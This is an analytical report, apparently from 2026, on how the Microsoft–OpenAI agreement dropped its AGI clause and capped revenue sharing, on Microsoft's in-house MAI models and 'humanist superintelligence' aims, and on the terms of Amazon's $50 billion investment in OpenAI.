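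The statement also reserved "stateless" APIs for Azure, even for requests that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. A stateless request includes everything the model needs to answer it, and the model keeps nothing afterwards. A stateful service stores earlier steps, which is useful for an agent working on a project over several days. This gave Amazon a possible role, since it could host the stateful services. The boundary is hard to enforce, though, because an agent with a memory still has to call a model repeatedly, and each call may look much like a stateless request.

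According to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, the Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI over their deal, which Microsoft thought breached its exclusive cloud partnership with OpenAI.

The dispute ended in an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though Azure still gets them first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) noted that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the amendment gave Microsoft's official permission for a direction OpenAI had already taken. By the end of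 July, Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share, but the evidence is thinner for the rest of the contract. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention AGI, the expert panel, the compute thresholds or Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms would end early if the panel verified AGI. The companies may have removed those terms or left them in place without comment.

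The table sets out the versions. Its last four rows give what Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI reached AGI.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 (unchanged in February 2026) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could declare AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify it | Nobody named |
| Test | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not published | None published |
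| Models and products | Any claim on AGI itself | Access to AGI, though one report disputes this | Nothing; rights run through 2032 | Nothing; rights run through 2032 |
| Research methods | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Rights that would otherwise last through 2030 | Not stated |
| Exclusivity | Its place as preferred partner | Not reported separately | Exclusive licence and exclusive API hosting | Nothing; Microsoft has already given it up |
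| Revenue share | Not reported | Not reported | All further sharing | Nothing; payments run through 2030 or until the cap |

### What the cap is worth

The companies did not publish the size of the cap. The Information reported that it is $38 billion, a figure Reuters (2026) relayed but could not immediately verify. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that the rate is 20%. At that rate, OpenAI's payments would reach $38 billion and stop once it had taken in $190 billion of revenue that counts toward the share.

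In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analysis, Rolfes (2026) estimated that OpenAI would reach the cap around 2028 and save $70 billion to $97 billion by 2030. Without a cap, it would have owed Microsoft $108 billion to $135 billion, based on OpenAI's own revenue projections. Those payments imply total revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion, whereas OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025.

Other figures in the same analysis imply a later date and a smaller saving. Rolfes gives a revenue target of about $30 billion for 2026 and a projection of roughly $62 billion for 2028. Even if OpenAI also made $62 billion in 2027, a generous assumption, its revenue from 2025 through 2028 would total about $167 billion. That is short of $190 billion, so OpenAI would reach the cap in 2029, or later if the count began only with the April amendment.

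Rolfes also suggests, based on evidence from early 2026, that revenue in 2030 might be $90 billion to $120 billion. If OpenAI's revenue were $120 billion in both 2029 and 2030, its six-year total would be about $407 billion. Without the cap, it would owe Microsoft $81 billion, so the cap would save it $43 billion. Those savings are still more than three times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but OpenAI only gets the larger savings if its business grows as fast as it hopes.

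The revenue share is a fairly small part of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion at an annual rate, and 20% of that is about $4.6 billion. So perhaps a fifth of the $24.1 billion was revenue share, and most of the rest was presumably payment for Azure. The revenue share probably matters more to Microsoft's profits than that fraction suggests, because receiving it costs almost nothing, whereas data centres are expensive to build and run.

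### Who gained from declaring AGI

Under the October terms, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI. If it met its 2026 revenue target of $30 billion, a successful declaration would have saved it about $6 billion a year. The declaration would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its API through Amazon, as OpenAI clearly wanted.

Microsoft had the opposite interest, though its stake of about 27% in OpenAI softened the conflict. For every dollar OpenAI saved, Microsoft would have lost a dollar but had a claim on roughly 27 cents of the savings. A declaration would also have lifted the compute thresholds, which applied only "prior to AGI being declared". That had some value for a company that wanted to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. But once the declaration was verified, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's research methods, just when they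 were likely to be most useful.

The agreement gave OpenAI an incentive both to build AGI quickly and to declare it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* argues that the October deal increased the pressure on OpenAI, partly because Microsoft could now enter the race to build AGI.

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board had reasons not to declare AGI. For years OpenAI relied exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026). Declaring AGI would have cut off the company whose computers OpenAI needed to run it. Microsoft would almost certainly have challenged the declaration in court, where a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. OpenAI could gain more by threatening to invoke the clause than by invoking it, and the October negotiations were a good opportunity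 to make that threat. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and some of its exclusivity, and gained rights to post-AGI models that the clause had put in doubt.

The clause only worked while AGI seemed close enough to worry Microsoft but not so close that OpenAI had to act. By 2026 AGI no longer seemed so distant. Serious observers were starting to argue that some models were close to it on at least some definitions, so a declaration of AGI was no longer far-fetched.

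### Why the companies dropped it

The conflict with Amazon most directly explains the timing. Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit in March, and the April amendment removed the exclusive rights it might have sued over. OpenAI could not easily have taken full advantage of Amazon's money and customers while every stateless request had to go to Microsoft's cloud.

That explains why exclusivity had to end, but the companies could have ended it and still tied the revenue share to AGI. OpenAI's plan to go public better explains why they cut that tie. An investor can estimate the cost of a capped 20% revenue share, but would find it very hard to price one that might end on any day an unnamed panel agreed with OpenAI that it had met an unpublished definition of AGI. Reuters noted that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger long-term case to investors. The Associated Press quoted the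 Wedbush analyst Dan Ives as saying that the amendment put OpenAI "on a strong path forward" to a listing.

Microsoft had its own reasons to settle. It had wanted to remove the clause since at least 2025, and it now has a right to payments that no announcement about AGI can stop. In exchange, it accepted the cap and gave up exclusivity. Ives thought the deal also suited Microsoft's effort to depend less on OpenAI and work with other developers such as Anthropic. Using several developers makes exclusive rights to any one of them less necessary for Microsoft.

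### A safeguard or an unworkable term

The best argument for the clause is that it kept commercial interests from controlling AGI. In its 2018 term sheet, another of the trial exhibits listed by The Verge, OpenAI told investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The 2019 contract applied the same thinking to Microsoft. If OpenAI built something powerful enough to transform the economy, its board, which had a duty to humanity, would decide what to do with it, and Microsoft, which had a duty to its shareholders, would have no claim. The clause was meant to prevent the "de facto control over AGI" that Musk, in a 2023 text message, worried Microsoft would have.

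For the clause to work, OpenAI's directors needed to be willing and able to act against their largest investor. That became doubtful in November 2023, when the board removed Altman as chief executive and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that could not uphold its decision to remove Altman would have struggled to withhold AGI from Microsoft, when far more money was at stake.

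The clause addressed only concentrated control of AGI, and would have done little to make the technology safe even with a stronger board. It restricted Microsoft's use of AGI but not OpenAI's, so OpenAI could have declared AGI, cut off Microsoft and immediately sold the same system to everyone else.

Most of the weakening of the safeguard came before the April 2026 amendment. The 2023 agreement had tied AGI to investors' profits, and the October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use models developed after AGI. After that, the panel's decision would still have affected exclusivity, research methods and money, but not whether Microsoft could use the most powerful models OpenAI sold. The April amendment mostly removed a commercial term that neither company could plan around.

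The October version did have some public value because its panel would have been an outside body with a formal role in judging whether a leading developer had built AGI. Governments and the public might have learned something from the panel's verdict, even though its purpose was to settle a commercial question. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so it would not have helped if OpenAI had built AGI and said nothing.

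Companies can still write technical progress into a contract. The AGI clause was unworkable because it used a vague word and left the judgment first to an interested party and then to an unnamed panel. The compute thresholds in the same October agreement show an alternative. Engineers can measure how much computing goes into a model, and the two companies managed to agree on a limit. They could similarly have tied Microsoft's rights to specific abilities, for instance by restricting access to any model that passed a named test for dangerous skills.

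Under the April terms, Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become. The October agreement had promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. The companies have not said what those guardrails were or whether they still apply.

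## Microsoft's own models and its superintelligence team

Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and also trains large models of its own. It says it aims to build a form of superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best people at most intellectual work.

### From OpenAI's models to its own

For years Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models to run products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. It built its own smaller models largely from other developers' work. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft made its Phi models by distillation, or training one model on the output of another, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Its MAI-DS-R1 was a modified version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation produces good small models quickly, but it leaves a company dependent on whoever trains the large ones.

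In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead a new consumer AI division. It also hired most of the staff of his startup, Inflection, and paid $650 million for rights to Inflection's intellectual property, The Information reported. Suleyman was soon overseeing MAI-1, the first in-house model since Microsoft's big investment in OpenAI that was large enough to compete with the best models. The division strained relations with OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.

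Microsoft's deal with OpenAI limited what Suleyman could do until a new agreement in October 2025 let Microsoft pursue AGI alone (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Nine days later, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other senior researchers shifted their focus to the team, according to *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025).

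### What "humanist superintelligence" means

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the goal as very advanced AI that always works for people. He expects the systems to "tend towards the domain specific". His examples are a cheap AI companion for everyone, a "medical superintelligence", and AI that helps to develop clean energy. The medical example is the furthest along. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge to readers, while Suleyman said human doctors reach about 20% at most.

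He ruled out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI and opposed AI that takes over people's roles instead of supporting them.

Suleyman's goal differs most clearly from AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, in autonomy. The Charter's definition requires a system to be highly autonomous, whereas Suleyman wants "real restrictions on autonomy". A system that could run most companies without human help would meet the Charter's definition but break Suleyman's limits. The Charter also requires breadth, so a medical system that outperformed every doctor but could do nothing else would fall far short of its definition, though it would suit Suleyman.

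Suleyman's goal is also harder to check than OpenAI's, which is itself vague. He mostly described how a system should behave rather than how capable it must be, and he gave no test for reaching the goal, no target date and no one to judge the result. Microsoft could therefore call almost any useful and obedient model a step toward humanist superintelligence.

Suleyman argues for the limits because people would have to control a self-improving system and keep it safe forever, and he wrote that he had never met anyone with a reassuring account of how to do that. He thinks narrower systems pose less severe problems. But developers, including Microsoft, usually make a specialised model by training a general one first. A company that wants the best medical AI therefore has a reason to build the most capable general model it can, which brings back the risk specialisation was meant to avoid.

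Suleyman accepted that less cautious developers might move faster. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability because accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines* reports that he later said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until the company had proved that people could control it, and called for independent audits.

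One reader on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, was surprised that Microsoft had published such an essay and took it as an honest attempt to think about the future, but worried that Suleyman's principle that "humans matter more than AI" could become an excuse to dismiss every ethical question about how people treat digital minds.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said in September 2026 that superintelligence must remain "under human control" and that any pursuit of it must "help humanity" (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He called for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use. The call for more control matches a service Microsoft sells, since it charges businesses to adapt its models to their own work.

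### The June 2026 models

Microsoft announced seven new models on June 2, 2026, though one, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, was not yet available. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) presents them as the first products of a system for improving models in repeated cycles, with more compute, better data and stricter tests each time. The table gives the sizes and main results that Microsoft published.

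| Model | Use | Size | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning and coding | 35 billion active parameters, about 1 trillion in total | 97.0% on AIME 2025; 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Fast, cheap coding | 5 billion active parameters | 51% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| MAI-Image-2.5 and its Flash version | Making and editing images | Not given | 1,403 points for MAI-Image-2.5 on the Arena image-editing leaderboard |
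| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turning speech into text | Not given | Lowest average error across 43 languages in Microsoft's comparison |
| MAI-Voice-2 and its Flash version | Turning text into speech | Not given | None given |

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 35 billion at a time because it is a "mixture of experts". Each expert layer contains 512 small networks, and the model uses eight of them for each token. It therefore needs much less computation to run than its full size suggests.

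Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the team made the model of the same name. They trained a base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, using about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and then on another 3.55 trillion tokens with more mathematics, science and code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on each attempt, to train three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. Finally, they combined the three into a single model.

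The team used no distillation from other companies' models, a break from the Phi series. It did keep one small piece of OpenAI's technology, the tokenizer, because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools. Microsoft may also have learned from OpenAI in other ways, since it had a contractual right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was a strong medium-sized model, but not a frontier one. At Microsoft's developer conference, Suleyman placed it "right alongside" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, according to the transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). But *Microsoft MAI vs Claude* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 won on three other tests, covering science, coding and computer use, while Microsoft's model led only on AIME, an American mathematics competition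 for school students. Microsoft's technical report makes a smaller claim than the speech, describing the model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is smaller than Opus. Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet in blind comparisons.

### The October 2026 comparison with OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had a better base model than OpenAI's and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. A base model is what comes out of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. It needs further training before customers can use it, so Suleyman's comparison did not cover finished products.

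One of the two was MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft had announced earlier that day. The other, code-named "Spud", was the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft tested how well each could understand and predict patterns in information, and MAI-Base-2 did better. Suleyman didn't compare finished products, so the result doesn't show which company's model would write better software or give better medical advice.

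GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and declared the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at once, and that Microsoft trained it on about 16,000 GB200 chips over 38 days. That is about 608,000 chip-days. If OpenAI really used four times as much compute, it would have needed roughly 2.4 million chip-days on the same hardware.

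Outsiders can't check that ratio, because Suleyman relied on Microsoft's non-public technical information about OpenAI's models. His other efficiency claim suggests treating the ratio with some caution. He told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of a comparable DeepSeek model, but Microsoft's public announcement gave a range of a quarter to a twelfth.

A better comparison followed in November, after OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that all leading developers report a measure called perplexity and agree on limits they would not pass until safety monitoring had caught up. Suleyman replied with a score for Microsoft's model on OpenAI's own test, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026).

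The score was a log-perplexity. To calculate it, testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

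Microsoft's model scored 0.819. OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. Microsoft was well past GPT-4 but at least 0.019 behind OpenAI's newest models, about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Suleyman now described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker claim than the one he had made to staff. Both claims can be true, since a model may do better on one collection of text than another. But the November result is more informative because Microsoft didn't choose the test. It suggests Microsoft had roughly matched OpenAI's previous generation in pre-training.

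### Self-sufficiency and interchangeable models

Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that its long-term mission is self-sufficiency. He wants Microsoft to build its own frontier models and tune them for particular industries. Suleyman has also said that Microsoft must be "truly self-sufficient in AI" while remaining OpenAI's partner, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Self-sufficiency here means that Microsoft could carry on if a supplier raised its prices, fell behind or left.

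Nadella has said that every model is substitutable. If he is right, Microsoft doesn't need to own the best one. It can give each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough, and earn its money from the software and customer relationships around the model.

In July 2026, Microsoft began using its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). It first introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash to about 10% of individual users of its code editor, VS Code. In Excel, its model matched GPT-5.6 on "the most common tasks" at lower cost, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). The less common tasks are probably harder and may still need a supplier's model.

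Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called using more varied models "a margin improvement opportunity", and Ehsan argued that Microsoft keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. That argument applies more clearly to Anthropic's models than to OpenAI's, because Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue in April. Replacing an OpenAI model presumably saves Microsoft mainly on computing, since a model with 5 billion active parameters is cheap to run.

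The size of the saving is uncertain. In June, Microsoft advertised its tuned Excel model as up to ten times more efficient than GPT-5.4, but according to a footnote in the transcript, that figure was a projection from public prices, adjusted for the size of the models, rather than a record of Microsoft's spending.

Microsoft's best chance of catching up may lie in its own business software. Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* describes Suleyman's plan to turn office work into training environments, in which a model practises a task and gets a score. Someone has to decide what counts as success, because a sales report can't be scored as clearly as a game of Go. Microsoft lets customers build such environments from their own work and keep the resulting model. The company reported that a model tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 on the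 firm's tasks at a tenth of the cost.

### How much Microsoft still depends on OpenAI

Microsoft's sources of AI revenue have changed much less than its choice of models. In August, Corden (2026) reported an estimate, based on the company's filings, that around 70% of that revenue comes from OpenAI.

Published figures give a similar answer. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and Ehsan put its whole AI business at more than $37 billion a year as of the quarter to March. On those figures, OpenAI's share is about 65%. The $37 billion projects one quarter's sales over a full year, so actual AI revenue for the year may have been lower. If it was $34.4 billion, OpenAI's share would be about 70%.

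OpenAI's portion of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on what Microsoft counts as AI revenue. The $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which probably came to around $4.6 billion. If Microsoft leaves those payments out of its AI business, OpenAI's portion falls to a little over half, which is still very high for a single customer.

Better MAI models won't reduce this dependence much, because the 70% measures Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer, and most of that money is rent for Azure's computers. Better models do make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI as a supplier. If they took business away from OpenAI, though, OpenAI would need less computing, and Microsoft's stake in it would lose value.

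The other 30% isn't free of OpenAI either. It presumably includes Copilot subscriptions and Azure sales that rely partly on OpenAI's models.

### What the goal has changed

Microsoft now builds very different models from those it built in 2024, mostly because it wants to be self-sufficient. A company that wanted cheaper software and a stronger position against its suppliers would have trained much the same models without mentioning superintelligence. The humanist goal is easier to see in a healthcare model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The model is for a single field, Mayo will own it, and Mayo's doctors will use it first.

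The rest of the range is more conventional. In November 2026, Microsoft released seven more models, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes mainly on price. MAI Code 2, for example, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft pitched the models to customers who want to run agents "24-7 doing real engineering work". That is in some tension with Suleyman's wish to restrict autonomy, although people still decide what the agents work on. Microsoft's general reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1 from June.

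Microsoft's purchasing has changed least. It still uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its products and has invested in both companies. In December, Suleyman said Microsoft would keep building larger models while giving customers access to frontier systems, even if its own stayed slightly behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Chief Says Future Models May Reach 1,000 Times Current Compute*.

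This means that, for now, Microsoft gives up fairly little by promising to put control ahead of capability. It can hold back its own models and still sell more powerful ones from companies that never agreed to Suleyman's limits. Its licence from OpenAI would even cover a highly autonomous system of the kind he has ruled out.

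## Amazon's investment in OpenAI and its own models

Amazon, like Microsoft, finances both OpenAI and Anthropic while training its own models. Amazon and OpenAI had been in contact since at least May 2023, when they signed a nondisclosure agreement, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. But GeekWire noted that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft left little room for a second cloud partner. Microsoft loosened those terms in October 2025, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI on February 27, 2026.

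### How Amazon agreed to pay

Amazon had to buy $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock on March 31 and committed to buy another $35 billion later, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator. The contract for the $35 billion, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is public except for several passages that Amazon blacked out.

Amazon would have to pay if either of two events occurred. The first was a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is among the missing passages. OpenAI had to report such an event within two business days, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The second was a stock market listing, for which OpenAI had to give Amazon at least six weeks' notice. Amazon would pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI made its S-1 public, whichever came later, so the money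 would normally arrive before the shares began trading.

Amazon could also pay earlier, at any time and in portions of any size. OpenAI could delay an early purchase by up to 20 business days for regulatory reasons, but it had no general right to refuse.

The price was about $687.69 a share in every case, apart from some technical adjustments. Amazon could therefore still pay $35 billion for shares worth $70 billion if OpenAI doubled in value. But it would have to pay $35 billion for shares worth $17.5 billion if OpenAI lost half its value and then went public.

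Amazon did not have to buy if OpenAI was bankrupt, had agreed to sell itself or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. A "Specified Event", another term whose definition Amazon redacted, would apparently suspend the obligation until the event ended. OpenAI had to tell Amazon soon after its senior managers learned of one. The event could be a lawsuit, which outsiders can bring and which can later end, but many other things would also fit. Two other redacted conditions concerned the companies' commercial agreements. Amazon could waive its own conditions and buy anyway.

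The commitment would expire on December 31, 2028, or earlier if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended. They had signed that agreement the same day to make services based on OpenAI's models available to Amazon and its cloud customers, but they did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how either company could have ended it, as GeekWire pointed out, or how easily OpenAI might have lost the $35 billion.

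### Whether the hidden milestone was AGI

Many readers have assumed that the Mandatory Funding Event was the arrival of AGI because of an article The Information published two days before the deal, while the companies were still negotiating. In it, three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives said the $35 billion "could hinge" on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it, according to Sharma, in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

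The claim became firmer as others repeated it. By May, Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI "must achieve" AGI to meet the milestone, citing the Financial Times. But Amazon's quarterly report, which Calcbench quoted, still referred only to "specified milestones".

The original report's sources may well have been right that AGI was in the draft. They were right about the two instalments, the amounts and the listing, so they probably knew the draft terms well.

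The usual evidence against an AGI clause in the Amazon contract is what Sam Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the contract had no such clause. Taken literally, though, the remark covers only deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have done. Altman could have said this and still agreed to a payment from Amazon that AGI would trigger, though he may have meant to rule out AGI terms in general.

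The contract's timetable is better evidence. OpenAI had to report the event within two business days, and Amazon had to pay up to $35 billion within five more. That schedule suits an event with an obvious date, such as reaching a revenue target, but would work badly for AGI in the ordinary sense. The companies would first have to agree that AGI had arrived, and the published text contains no procedure for deciding, such as an expert panel. The hidden definition could include a procedure or a number. Microsoft and OpenAI had once tied AGI to about $100 billion of profits, and a similar test could have fitted Amazon's timetable.

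Amazon also used the plural "milestones," so AGI could be one of several. It is plausible that AGI appeared somewhere in the final terms, but unlikely that $35 billion depended on that term alone.

By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion. It paid $13.7 billion of the remaining $35 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*. Drecksler noted that Amazon did not disclose which milestones released the money. The payments therefore do not establish that OpenAI reached the secret milestone, even though it had not gone public.

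Amazon may have bought the shares without any milestone forcing it to. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it bought them in at least two portions, which looks much more like the early purchases it could make at its own discretion. However, if regulators had approved only some of the shares, Amazon could have bought those first and the rest later, even after a mandatory event. It is also possible that the first portion was voluntary and a milestone forced the second. Amazon could have made the payments without OpenAI having built AGI, and OpenAI did not proclaim an "AGI era" until September.

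Paying early let Amazon lock in February's price and remove the risk that the commitment would lapse. It did so despite negative free cash flow. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reported at the end of July that the figure had fallen to minus $7.6 billion. Amazon also gave up some leverage by paying early. Until July, OpenAI stood to lose billions if the collaboration agreement ended, but under the published terms the last payment removed that threat.

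### What Amazon received

Amazon received shares in OpenAI and gained it as a very large customer. GeekWire reported that the February funding round raised $110 billion and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. On those figures, Amazon's $50 billion bought about 6% of the company, before any dilution by later investors.

Amazon announced that OpenAI had agreed to spend $100 billion on AWS over eight years, on top of its earlier $38 billion contract. OpenAI also agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. The commitment covers the current Trainium3 chip and its successor, Trainium4. OpenAI became the second major developer to commit to Trainium, after Anthropic. A second large customer matters to Amazon because Anthropic's use of the chip might be due to its close relationship with Amazon.

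$100 billion spread evenly over eight years is $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment equals four years of the additional spending. By the same rough measure, Amazon's April 2026 offer to Anthropic would cover two and a half years at most, and Amazon has paid only part of it. The OpenAI deal is therefore more exposed to the criticism that Amazon is funding its own sales. Amazon has also taken on the risk sooner with OpenAI, having paid for all its shares before the Trainium capacity comes into use. However, the published parts of the equity contract do not require OpenAI to spend Amazon's money at AWS. OpenAI can use the cash for anything now and pay its AWS bills later from sales, if its sales are large enough.

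The companies also agreed to develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's consumer products, which Amazon's teams can adapt. In the announcement, Amazon presented these models as an addition to its Nova family, but they also gave it a fallback if Nova fell short.

The rest of the deal had to accommodate Microsoft, which still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's stateless APIs, which keep no data between requests. Amazon and OpenAI would instead build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Bedrock, in which an agent could remember earlier work, use software tools and data, and run programs.

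The division was less clear for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that manage teams of AI agents. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute it, but Frontier would still run on Azure, according to GeekWire. A business could therefore buy Frontier through Amazon and run it on Microsoft's computers. But Amazon also listed Frontier among the uses of OpenAI's new Trainium capacity, so the companies may have planned to split the hosting.

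This arrangement lasted two months. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights on April 27, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was available in Bedrock the next day, according to Belcourt's summary of Amazon's first-quarter earnings call. Amazon can now sell ordinary access to OpenAI's models as well as the stateful service. It had agreed to invest the $50 billion before it could do so, so the amendment made its deal considerably better.

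### Amazon's AGI organisation

Amazon has had an AGI team since 2023, but it does not appear to have published a definition of AGI. The closest thing is a comment by Yanbei Chen, an applied scientist, on a recruitment page. Chen contrasted the team's work with an earlier job building individual models and described AGI as "unifying functionalities like image, video, audio, and speech into one powerful model" (Amazon's page on the team). This describes a multimodal model well, but it is one employee's account of a job. It is also much easier to meet than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, since a model could handle all four kinds of material and still do most jobs badly.

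Amazon's leaders have described their aim in more commercial terms. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who is in charge of Amazon's models, said in June 2026 that he hoped to be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". He conceded that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. His goal is relative to competitors, so Amazon could reach it without anyone building AGI.

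Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, led Amazon's AGI team from 2023 and oversaw the Nova models. In December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Prasad was leaving and that DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive, would run a new organisation for models, chips and quantum computing (Fortune's *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (2025)). In his memo to staff, Jassy cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software" (Amazon). Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took over the team that builds the base models.

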